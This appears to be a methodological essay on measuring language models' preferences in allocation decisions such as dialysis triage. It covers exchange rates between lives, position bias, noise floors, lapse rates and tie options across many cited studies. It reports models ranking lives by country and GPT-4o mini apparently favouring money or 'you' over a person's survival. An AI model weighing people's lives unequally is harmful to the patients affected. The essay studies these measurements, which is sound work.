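The method also works for numbers of lives, with ln N as one attribute and a constant for each group. This estimates the slope and the gap together, whereas Mazeika and colleagues first fitted a separate utility for every quantity and then fitted a curve to those utilities. Their first stage doesn't require more of a good thing to have higher utility. A critic who reran the experiments with the published code found that the fit sometimes gave $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000. Mazeika replied that some noise is normal when the fit uses only a sample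 of the pairs, and that the dollar amounts often came out in the right order when it used all of them. However, the separate stages let researchers check whether a logarithmic curve fits at all.

The simple logit assumes that every year of age counts the same and that attributes add up without affecting each other. Researchers can relax these assumptions with extra terms, such as one that lets age matter more when the odds are poor. The logit also fails when one attribute decides every answer. For the two DeepSeek models that always chose the younger kidney patient, the fitted weight on age would grow without limit.

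### What the numbers can bear

Utilities have no natural zero. Suppose a fit gives a mean utility of 2 for treating Patient A and 1 for treating Patient B. These values don't show that Patient A counts twice as much, because adding 10 to every utility would change the ratio from 2:1 to 12:11 without changing any predicted choice. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

A quantity found by setting two utilities equal doesn't have this problem, because the added 10 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The size of the unit doesn't matter either. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the predicted choices stay the same, and so does exp(g / a), because the gap and the slope double together. Researchers can therefore claim that two people in one group have the same fitted utility as one person in another, but not that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

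The held-out questions use the same wording as the others, so a good fit on them shows only that one ranking describes the model's choices with that wording. A model could have a 92 percent fit in both English and Korean with a different ranking in each language.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for this. They asked the questions in English and six other languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish). They also changed the punctuation and capitalization, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B, and put the question after long extracts from software projects. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Changing the temperature also barely changed the average utilities (correlations were above 0.99).

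However, these checks compared whole lists of utilities, and two lists can correlate highly even when an exchange rate differs greatly between them. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and translation shifts each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the two versions would still be about 0.98. But if the slope a is 0.25, a 0.2 change in the gap between two groups' utilities changes their exchange rate by a factor of 2.2. The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found between tasks fit this pattern.

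### Saving lives or hearing good news

*Utility Engineering* asks the model which state of the world it would prefer, without specifying what happens to the people in the other option. The critic who reran the code argued that models may take this to mean which piece of news they would rather hear.

The argument began when a critic asked GPT-4o mini to choose between one person surviving a terminal illness and receiving $30, and the model put a 68 percent probability on the money. Its explanation described the money as a direct benefit to itself and did not mention that the person would otherwise die. When the options were reversed, it almost always chose the person's survival. Mazeika could not reproduce the answer and pointed out that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted ranking. The critic later got different probabilities at different times for the same prompt. The example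 is therefore weak evidence about how the model ranks lives and money, but the critic's objection doesn't depend on it.

The critic's clearer example was malaria. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good. The same news about someone in the United States also means that someone there caught malaria, which is rare and might point to an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more. Mazeika replied that the actual questions mentioned only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere, so a recovery implies nothing unusual about a country. The critic thought a milder form of the problem remained.

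To test the idea, the critic rewrote the options so that each one also stated who would die. For example, one option became 600 Christians surviving and 500 Muslims dying, and the other became 500 Muslims surviving and 600 Christians dying. If the models had already understood the question as a choice of whom to save, this would have added no information. But both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between countries, though the rates were still not exactly one to one.

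This is strong evidence that the size of the rates depends on the wording, but weaker evidence for the news explanation, because mentioning deaths might also prompt a model to treat the groups equally. A test could distinguish the two explanations by stating that the other group's fate is the same under both options, which would mention death without making the model trade one group's lives for the other's.

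Mazeika replied that the questions deliberately describe observations for the model to judge against an assumed background. Adding the deaths describes different states of the world, so the utilities may differ too. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it weakens the headline claim, because preferring one observation to another is not the same as being willing to give up ten lives for one. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues list the unstated background as a limitation. For instance, a model that believes doctors have already cured cancer might assign little utility to news of a cure. They say they found little distortion from this in practice.

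The critic also questioned the result about GPT-4o's own well-being. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, a year of healthy life was worth much more when it went to "you" than when the text specified that "you" meant an AI assistant. The model may not have interpreted "you" as an AI in the original wording, in which case its answers are not evidence of selfishness.

Mazeika also conceded that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the models could reason before answering. Mazeika compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgments, but gave no figures at the time. This concession matters more for allocation than the dispute over wording, because a hospital would have little reason to demand a single letter with no reasoning. The ten-to-one rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model used in a hospital would choose between patients. Forced choice may also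 have exaggerated the rate. Researchers have since tested this by adding a neutral option to the same questions.

### Weak preferences and careless choices

A model that picks Patient A 75 percent of the time may have a weak preference for Patient A. Or it may have a strong preference but answer at random half the time, since half of those random answers will also be Patient A. A plain Thurstonian or logit fit treats these cases alike.

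Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and errors together. For a single choice between two options, their rule is

P(A over B) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))) + ε / 2

V is again a weighted sum of attributes. The lapse rate ε is the share of answers that don't depend on the options. The precision β measures how closely the remaining answers follow V. With low precision, the model makes more mistakes when the options are close in V, but it still gets easy cases right. Lapses are equally common in easy and hard cases.

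A tester can tell the two apart by changing the facts so that Patient A's advantage triples. If the original 75 percent came from a weak preference, Patient A's share should rise to 96 percent. If it came from a strong preference with random answers half the time, it should stay at 75 percent. A test of triage should therefore include some easy cases, such as two patients who differ only in their chance of success, 90 percent for one and 10 percent for the other. If a model with a clear preference for better odds still picks the patient with the 10 percent chance 5 percent of the time, its lapse rate is about 10 percent.

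Ignoring lapses can inflate an exchange rate. For example, a model with a precision of 1, a slope of 1 and a gap of 0.7 between two groups has a true rate of about 2. If one in five of its answers is random, it picks the favored group 63 percent of the time at equal numbers, instead of 67 percent. It picks 100 people over one person from the same group only 89 percent of the time, instead of 99 percent. Fitting a logit without lapses to these two results gives a gap of 0.55 and a slope of 0.46, and therefore an exchange rate of 3.3. Random answers distort the results most where the choice should be obvious, so they make the model look less responsive to numbers than it is.

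Doubling every weight and halving the precision, β, gives exactly the same predictions, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a model has strong preferences or applies weak ones consistently. Abels and colleagues therefore require the absolute values of the main weights to add up to 1. The weights then describe relative priorities, which are enough to calculate an exchange rate.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games in which it could gain at the expense of a partner or the environment. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times each. The repetitions show how much answers vary when the scenario stays the same, and the other scenarios cover a wider range of trade-offs. Since a game can last several rounds, the full method also accounts for short-sighted planning and a habit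 of repeating the previous move.

The joint fit predicted held-out choices better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect choices. That version left out all the sources of error at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lapse rate contributed. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from errors. A model that gives little to its partner might put little weight on the partner's gain, or it might fail to plan ahead.

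Allowing for errors did not make the weights agree across tasks either. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices from economics and psychology, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. All three models weighed the other person's payoff about equally with their own in these choices, but they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games with no instructions about what to value.

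## Telling a real shift from noise

A model may answer a reworded question differently because the new wording changed how the model weighs the patients, or just by chance, as sometimes happens when the original question is repeated. To tell these apart, a tester has to measure how often the answer changes across repeats of the same question.

### Setting the noise floor

Suppose a model picks Patient B for the dialysis place with probability p each time someone asks. Its answers to the same question will sometimes differ, as people's do when they repeat kidney decisions. Two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent at p = 0.9. This flip rate for an unchanged question is the noise floor.

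Now suppose a new wording lowers the probability to 0.8. One answer to each version will disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26 percent of cases. It is tempting to subtract 18 from 26 and blame the wording for 8 points. But the new version is also noisier in its own right, since two answers to it disagree 32 percent of the time. If p and q are the probabilities under the two versions, then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

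The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two noise floors, which is 25 percent here. The shift adds only (0.1)², or 1 percentage point. *Instability Floors* (2026), which applies this rule to audits of clinical AI agents, recommends measuring the noise floor under both versions.

A flip rate can fall below the original floor even when the shift is large. If a new wording raises p from 0.6 to 0.9, the two versions disagree 42 percent of the time, which is less than the original floor of 48 percent. A tester who compared the flip rate only with that floor would conclude that nothing had changed. It is better to estimate p under each version and compare the estimates, which gives a 10-point shift in the first example and a 30-point shift in the second.

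The noise floor also differs between kinds of decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) quotes measurements for one clinical agent that changed its action in 2.2 percent of repeated pairs when deciding whether to escalate to intensive care, but in 17.9 percent when deciding whether to be cautious with a controlled drug. A floor measured on easy triage cases therefore can't be used for hard ones.

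Definitions of the flip rate vary too. Chandak and colleagues, whose repeat baseline was 3 percent, counted the answers that differed from the model's majority answer to the original question. A model with p = 0.9 scores 10 percent on that measure, although two of its answers would disagree 18 percent of the time. Their 3 percent therefore corresponds to a disagreement of up to 6 percent between two answers. One advantage of their measure is that it rises by as much as p falls, so a drop in p from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it from 10 to 20 percent.

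Setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise but may not eliminate it. In *Instability Floors*, three of four locally run models always repeated their decisions at temperature 0. The fourth gave conflicting decisions 2.7 percent of the time, and a model hosted on a company's servers did so 2.3 percent of the time. The text of an answer varies more than the decision. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24 percent of GPT-4o mini's runs at temperature 0, but differently worded answers can recommend the same patient.

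Temperature 0 also hides how likely the model was to choose each option. If the model answers with a single letter, a rewording that lowers the probability of choosing Patient B from 51 to 49 percent flips the answer nearly every time, but a drop from 95 to 55 percent never does. To detect the larger drop, testers need repeated answers at a higher temperature or the token probabilities.

### When the order of the patients decides

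Counterbalancing means asking each question equally often in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did. If the model picks Patient A 80 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent when A comes second, the average is 60 percent. That looks like a mild preference for Patient A, but it doesn't show the 40-point gap between the orders. In the logit from the previous section, these figures imply an advantage of 0.5 for Patient A and a bonus of 0.9 for whoever comes first. At 0.10 per percentage point of success, Patient A's advantage is equivalent to about five points and coming first is equivalent to nine.

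Reordering the options can change far more answers than chance variation does. When *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated an audit of 1.19 million answers to questions about social groups, 0.52 percent of the answers changed. Swapping the options changed 38 to 73 percent of answers from some small models.

An average over many questions can also hide the effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies. In one study, swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.5 percent of pairs, but the average bias toward either position was almost zero, because the model favored the first statement in some pairs and the second in others. Identical requests gave the same winner 98.6 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the 8.5 percent.

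Counterbalancing also makes a model that ignores the options look neutral. To measure how often this happens, Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each one 20 times in each order of the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which the researchers call a position lock. DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11.

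A model that answers at random has a 34 percent chance of giving the same majority letter in both orders, so about six of the 18 dilemmas would look locked by chance. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine are not. The share of locked dilemmas also depended on how the researchers ran the model. For Opus, it was 61 percent through Anthropic's command-line tool, 39 percent through its API, and 22 percent with reasoning turned on.

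A tester can avoid the problem by looking at both orders before averaging:

| Patient A chosen when first | Patient A chosen when second | Average | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | Prefers A, with some position bias |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | Leans toward A, but the order decides |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No preference |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Position lock |

The average is a fair summary of the first row, where the model usually picks the same patient in both orders. In the second row, the majority choice changes with the order, so the model has no consistent preference between these patients. The 60 percent can still go into a fit that has a term for position. The report should always include the gap between the two orders, because a clinic's software will probably list patients in one order, by name or arrival time, and the average would not describe the model's choices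 in that order.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias has most of its effect when two options are close in utility, so we should expect undecided pairs between similar claimants. A bias that also decides easy cases does more damage, because averaging turns every answer that depends on position into an even split. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 sets of choices between texts by people and by models, and order decided a median of 40 percent of the items. If 40 percent of answers depended on position alone in the previous section's example of lapses, a logit fitted to the averages would give an exchange rate of 4 when the true rate was 2.

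### What each measure misses

A study can summarize the effect of a perturbation in several ways, and each can look reassuring when something important has changed.

| Measure | What it reports | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | Share of cases in which the decision changes | Direction and size of the shift |
| Mean probability shift | Average change in the chance of a given choice | Whether priorities changed or choices only became less sharp |
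| Rank correlation | Similarity of two rankings, from −1 to 1 | Changes near the cutoff, and exchange rates |
| Ratio of exchange rates | The new rate divided by the old one | How consistently the model applies the rate |
| Entropy of repeated answers | Spread of the answers, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly split) | Which option the model picks |

A mean probability shift can be signed or absolute. In the signed version, opposite shifts cancel, so the mean is zero if a rewording raises the older patient's chance of being chosen by 20 points in half the cases and lowers it by 20 in the rest. The absolute version counts both, but sampling noise keeps it above zero in practice, even when the rewording has no effect. If the true probability stays at 0.8 and the tester asks ten times under each version, the two estimates will differ by about 14 points on average. The absolute version therefore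 needs its own noise baseline. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured one by running its triage questions twice without changes. The choice rates drifted by 1.1 points on average, compared with 15.0 points when the prompt contained something meant to influence the model.

Rank correlation weights every position in a ranking equally, but an allocation depends only on who falls above the cutoff. If ten patients compete for two beds and a rewording swaps the second and third patients, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.99, even though a different patient gets the second bed.

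If a model picks one of two options with probability p, the entropy of its answer is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.72 at p = 0.8. A model that always picks Patient A under one wording and always picks Patient B under another has zero entropy under both, so entropy measured within each wording misses the change. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early solution to this problem. Its survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios in six forms, which combined two orders of the actions with three templates. The templates asked the model to answer with a letter, to repeat the action it preferred, or to say whether it preferred one action to the other. Each model answered each form five or ten times at temperature 1.

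They then calculated two numbers. One is the average entropy within each form, which measures how uncertain the model is when the question stays fixed. The other is consistency, which is 1 minus the average distance between the answers to each form and the answers to all forms together. With their measure of distance, this works out as

consistency = 1 − (entropy of all answers together − average entropy within forms)

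Suppose one model always picks Patient A in three of the forms and always picks Patient B in the other three, while another picks each patient half the time in every form. Both choose Patient A 50 percent of the time overall, but the first has a within-form entropy of 0 and a consistency of 0, while the second has a value of 1 for both. Scherrer and colleagues found this contrast in scenarios with an obvious right answer. OpenAI's smallest models were certain within each form but changed their answers between forms, whereas the smallest models from Google and the BigScience project were consistently uncertain.

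All 28 models are now several generations old, but the method still works. It has two weaknesses for testing allocations. A single consistency score doesn't show whether the order or the template caused an inconsistency, although examining the answers would. When a model gave no valid answer to some form of a scenario, the researchers recorded its probability as 50 percent, which makes a refusal look like indifference.

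### Less decisive choices, or a different trade-off

A rewording can make a model less decisive without changing its priorities. For example, suppose two 40-year-old dialysis patients have waited equally long, but one has a 22-point better chance of success. With the weights from the previous section, the model picks that patient 90 percent of the time. If a new format halves every weight, the figure drops to 75 percent, but one year of age still offsets 0.6 points of success because both weights shrank by the same factor. The mean probability shift would be 15 points, while the ratio of exchange rates would be exactly 1.

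*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tests how models choose hotels, using 3,600 tasks built from real New York hotels. Kireyev gave each task to 28 models with the hotels in both orders, and excluded five models from the preference estimates because they took the first hotel listed at least 88 percent of the time. For the other models, Kireyev used a logit to estimate the weights of price, review score and other features in their choices. The ratio of the review score weight to the price weight shows how many dollars a model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale.

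Kireyev then tried four other prompts on six models. One put the hotel facts into JSON, a structured data format, and another moved the price to the top. A third had the model book for a value-conscious client, and the last let it reason before answering. The weights of two models show how differently a prompt can act:

| Model and prompt | Weight on price (logarithm) | Weight on review score | Dollars per review point |
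| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, original | −1.56 | 0.80 | 128 |
| Qwen3 4B, JSON | −0.39 | 0.32 | 203 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | −5.56 | 1.56 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, value-conscious client | −2.01 | 1.73 | 215 |

With JSON, both of Qwen's weights shrank, and the hotels' features hardly predicted its choices any more. The dollar figure for its trade-off between price and reviews rose, but the standard error was $84, so the rise could be noise. When Gemma booked for a client, its weight on reviews barely changed but its weight on price fell by almost two thirds, so its dollar figure tripled.

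Across all the prompts, no model began to prefer worse reviews, and only one price weight turned positive, at 0.03 with a standard error of 0.14. Kireyev concludes that the format changes how sharply a model chooses but not the direction of its preferences. That is true of the signs of the weights, but the size of the trade-off often changed too. Reasoning lowered the dollar figure in all five models that Kireyev tested with it, from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. A tester can therefore rely on the sign to learn whether a model values better odds for a patient, but not to learn how many years of age those odds outweigh.

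It therefore helps to report sharpness and trade-off separately, as *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) does. It reports each trade-off score with a reliability score, which measures how coherent the choices are, and a competency score, which measures how well the model does when it has only one goal. In the dialysis case, a competency test could ask the model simply to pick the patient with the better chance of success. If the model can't do that, its trade-offs between success and age are weak evidence of its priorities.

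### Steady doctors' advice and unsteady housing lists

Two studies seem to conflict on whether models give the same answer when asked again. In ValuePrism, Chandak and colleagues' test of 50 clinical dilemmas, 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero over ten answers to each dilemma. Among the 25 physicians, the median was 0.855, the entropy of an 18-to-7 split. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians most.

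Each physician answered once, so the physicians' entropy measures disagreement between people, while a model's entropy measures how much its own answers vary. A single physician asked ten times might also have answered consistently, as most people in the kidney studies did except on close pairs. It would be fairer to compare the physicians' disagreement with the disagreement between models. The priorities that Chandak and colleagues inferred for the 12 models differed substantially from one another.

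The repetitions also don't test for position bias, because the researchers seem to have set the order of the two options once per dilemma. Ten identical answers don't prove that a model would always choose the same option, since a model that picks an option 75 percent of the time will pick it ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. Consistency within one version of a model also doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly unanimous answers on 46 of the 50 dilemmas, but its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six.

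Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, studied who should get help with housing in St. Louis. They asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, to compare pairs of households based on answers to real intake questionnaires, and combined the results into a ranking by need. They did everything twice with each model. The rank correlations between the two runs were low:

| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
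| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The two models' rankings also differed from each other. Llama's correlated negatively with the city's main vulnerability score in all three groups and DeepSeek's correlated positively, but all the correlations were weak.

In another part of the study, eight mostly larger models compared ten pairs of households ten times each, using short tables of facts. The models mostly repeated their choices within each pair, much as in ValuePrism, but they differed from one another. When they saw only predictions of which household would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always gave the more intensive help to the household at higher risk, while the other seven favored the one at lower risk.

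The low correlations come from small models that read long questionnaires, and the ranking method may have lowered them further. Each run compared a random 40 percent of the possible pairs, and the two runs may have drawn different ones. That should matter little for a model with a clear ranking, because each single adult would still be in about 130 comparisons, but it matters much more if the model often chooses by position. Llama 3 8B was one of the five models that Kireyev excluded for taking the first hotel. If it has a similar bias here and the order of the households also changed between runs, the two rankings could be almost unrelated. Running the same pairs again in the same order, and then in reverse, would show how much of the disagreement is chance and how much is position bias.

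### How much evidence a claim needs

Smaller shifts take more answers to detect. If a model's rate of choosing one patient over another falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a tester needs about 200 answers to each version of the prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. Spreading the answers over many cases is usually better than repeating a few cases many times. Suppose the effect of a rewording varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the tester can collect 500 answers per version. The standard error of the average shift is about 3.1 points with 50 cases repeated ten times each, and 5.2 points with ten cases repeated 50 times each.

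Every version of the question should use the same cases. If the English questions were about one set of patients and the Spanish questions about another, the patients could account for a difference in the results. Using the same cases lets the tester subtract one version's probability from the other's for each case and check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. *Instability Floors* recommends a signed test of this kind for the overall direction, and repeated answers for any claim about a single case. Ten answers about the same two patients aren't ten independent cases, so the tester should treat each case as one unit when calculating the uncertainty. Kireyev did this by resampling whole pairs of hotels.

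A test that finds no shift is informative only if it could have detected one, which can be checked by simulating a shift of known size. For example, a simulated model could follow the fitted weights but give Patient A an extra 0.2 under the new wording, equivalent to two points of success. If the analysis detects this in only 30 of 100 simulations, failing to detect a shift in the real model is only weak evidence against effects that small. Chandak and colleagues similarly simulated 500 decision-makers with known priorities to check that their method could recover those priorities.

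Even with enough data, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect. An equivalence test assumes that the shift is large enough to matter unless the data rule that out. The tester decides in advance which shifts are too small to matter, for example those under 5 points in either direction, and claims equivalence only if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits. In the example with 50 cases, an estimated shift of 1 point would have an interval from about −4 to 6. The shift isn't significantly different from zero, but it fails the equivalence test because the interval extends above 5. With about 210 cases, the interval would run from −1.5 to 3.5, and the shift would pass.

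The choice of limits can decide the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a 5-point limit on the grounds that the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for limits of 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest limit that the data support, so that the researchers can't pick a convenient one. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a limit taken from the data only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. A test of triage should set its limit in advance, based on whether a shift within that limit could change who gets treated, because that is what matters to patients. It can also report the tightest limit the data support.

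Running many tests produces false alarms. Kireyev tested 184 weights, and at the 5 percent level about nine would have looked significant even if none had an effect. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is looser and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In *PriceBench*, 155 weights were significant before any correction, 138 after Bonferroni and all 155 after Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni is better suited to claiming that a particular wording harms a particular group, while Benjamini–Hochberg works for finding wordings to examine further.

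Errors in reading a model's answers can also make its priorities look unstable. In the study by Won and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma. Their software extracted an "A" or a "B" from the text anyway, which made Haiku look position-locked on that dilemma. The researchers could correct the mistake because they had kept the full answers as well as the letters.

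## Allowing ties, lotteries and refusals

When a model is forced to choose between patients, it has to pick one even if it is indifferent, and whatever influences that pick then looks like a priority. Repeating the question doesn't rule this out, because the model can give the same answer a hundred times only because it has to choose. Suppose a model scores "A" above "B" by 0.04, a difference too small to mean anything. It picks A 51 percent of the time at temperature 1 but every time at temperature 0, which looks like an absolute priority. Swapping the order of the options reveals the mistake if the lean follows position, but not if it follows a detail of the patient, such as nationality.

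The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer, but the possible third answers have different effects. Declaring a tie means judging the two claims equal, and it leaves the bed unassigned. A lottery assigns the bed, with equal chances for both patients. A refusal or a referral leaves the decision to someone else.

### GPT-4o with and without a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether forced choice had produced GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. They took the 11 countries from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* and asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another. In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The other version used a four-point scale without that option, so every answer favored one country. They ran each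 pair in both orders, three times, at temperature 1.

The countries' average scores differed on the four-point scale, so the results ranked lives by country. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

The result is good evidence that the ranking appears only when the format requires one. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o values the lives equally, because "No preference" is also the safe answer when the two lives are from different countries. It also does not test the ten-to-one rate directly, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and always compared one life with one life.

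Choices between unequal numbers of lives would be more informative. Suppose that, with the neutral answer available, GPT-4o prefers saving two Americans to saving one Japanese person, and also prefers saving two Japanese people to saving one American. Its exchange rate in that format must then lie between one half and two, which excludes ten to one. But if it still answers "No preference" when choosing between one life and a hundred, the answer is a stock phrase and gives no evidence about whether it values the lives equally.

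### What a polite tie can hide

A pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) let models favor themselves, favor others or choose a "Balanced" option, and every model chose "Balanced" every time. The researchers switched to forced choice because these identical answers couldn't be used to compare the models.

Scarcity is another reason to force a choice. If a ward has one free bed and the model rates two patients as equal, some default in the software will determine who gets it, perhaps by taking the first name on the list.

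Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, argue that frequent neutral answers are a poor sign of fairness. They asked models to choose between social groups without giving facts that would justify the choice, much like asking whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach math. When they added a neutral option, the models gave fewer definite answers, but those answers still heavily favored one group.

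That lean is harder to interpret than it seems, because ties remove some answers more than others. To see this, add a threshold t to the logit, so that the model declares a tie unless one patient's advantage, including random variation, is larger than t:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t + d))

Here d is V_A − V_B, and the rest of the probability goes to the tie. In a forced choice, t is 0. If d is 0.5, which is worth about five points of success in the dialysis example, the model picks Patient A 62 percent of the time in a forced choice. If t is 3, the model declares a tie 89 percent of the time, picks A 8 percent of the time and picks B 3 percent. Patient A then gets 72 percent of the definite answers, although the model's preference hasn't changed.

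Dropping the ties therefore exaggerates the lean, while counting each tie as half a vote understates it, at 52 percent. Participants' coin flips in the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues also distorted the vote in both directions. A report should give all three shares (A, B and tie) and let readers combine them.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found evidence for both sides of this argument. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflict. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings of values correlated at about 0.2 when both parts forced a choice. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and the researchers dropped those answers. Many of the forced answers to the abstract questions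 were therefore probably noise, but the forced choices in the dilemmas did reflect preferences that the model stated when it could have answered "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models. This may be weak evidence about their preferences, because some models answered nearly every dilemma neutrally, leaving few choices from which to rank 16 values.

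### Models that rarely flip a coin

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues let models avoid hard choices, but they rarely did. The models differed from human judgments on several attributes. They often put light drinking ahead of youth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of the human majority. On pairs of patients that had divided people in earlier research, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterward, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

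Some of these weights also depended on what else was in the conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku always put youth first when each pair was presented in a new conversation, but tended to put light drinking first when the conversation included their earlier answers.

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated their 14 basic pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. Most models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others, but much less often than people did. The researchers also tried four other labels for the third option, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose it. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 chose the coin flip almost every time, but much of their output was gibberish, so these choices can't be taken as considered judgments.

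Further training changed the models' behavior considerably. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, which means that they continued the models' training on a small set of examples, in this case 3,960 decisions by 132 people. They then tested the models on other decisions by the same people:

| Method | Correct with two options | Correct with a coin flip allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58% | 45% |
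| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| Decision tree fitted to the same data | 78% | 64% |

Qwen, the best of the four models, did about as well as a decision tree, a simple statistical method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It therefore probably learned most of what can be predicted about these choices from age, drinking and dependents. Showing models 20 of one person's decisions in the prompt, without any training, did not clearly help them predict that person's other decisions.

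Before fine-tuning, none of the four models flipped a coin. Afterward they often did, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the people's flips. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. Part of the failure may be unavoidable, because the training combined everyone's decisions and people can disagree about whether to flip for similar patients. A fairer test would check whether the models flip more often on the kinds of pairs where more people do.

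### Models that usually choose a lottery

Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the kidney study, found nearly the reverse in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. The models they tested held patients as responsible for drinking, smoking or using drugs as people did, but unlike most people, the models chose "Decide Randomly" in 82.6 percent of trials.

To see whether the label mattered, the researchers renamed the third option and repeated the question with five models, four of which ran both with and without written reasoning:

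| Label of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the overall effect of the label as small, but the average combines two different patterns. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which account for four of the nine configurations, chose the third option every time, whatever its label. If each configuration contributed equally, the other five chose it about 63 percent of the time when it was labeled "Decide randomly" and about 26 percent when it was labeled "Decline to choose". Taken together, those models do distinguish a lottery from a refusal. The experiment can't show whether Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite favor a fair draw or just avoid choosing.

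The models' explanations support the first reading. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient as highly responsible and still chose the lottery. In 97 percent of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted the explanations mainly by keywords and a model may write a justification that didn't influence its choice.

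The question format also made lotteries more common. Each allocation question came with a second question about whether it would be unfair to decide based on the patient's behavior, and a single conversation covered many similar cases. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately, the share of lotteries fell from 83 to 64 percent.

Written reasoning raised the rate of lotteries from 81.5 to 88.0 percent in the same models, but in the forced comparisons of Marcuzzi and colleagues, reasoning strengthened the models' bias. The two results are compatible if reasoning tends to lead models to choose a lottery when one is available and to argue for one of the candidates otherwise.

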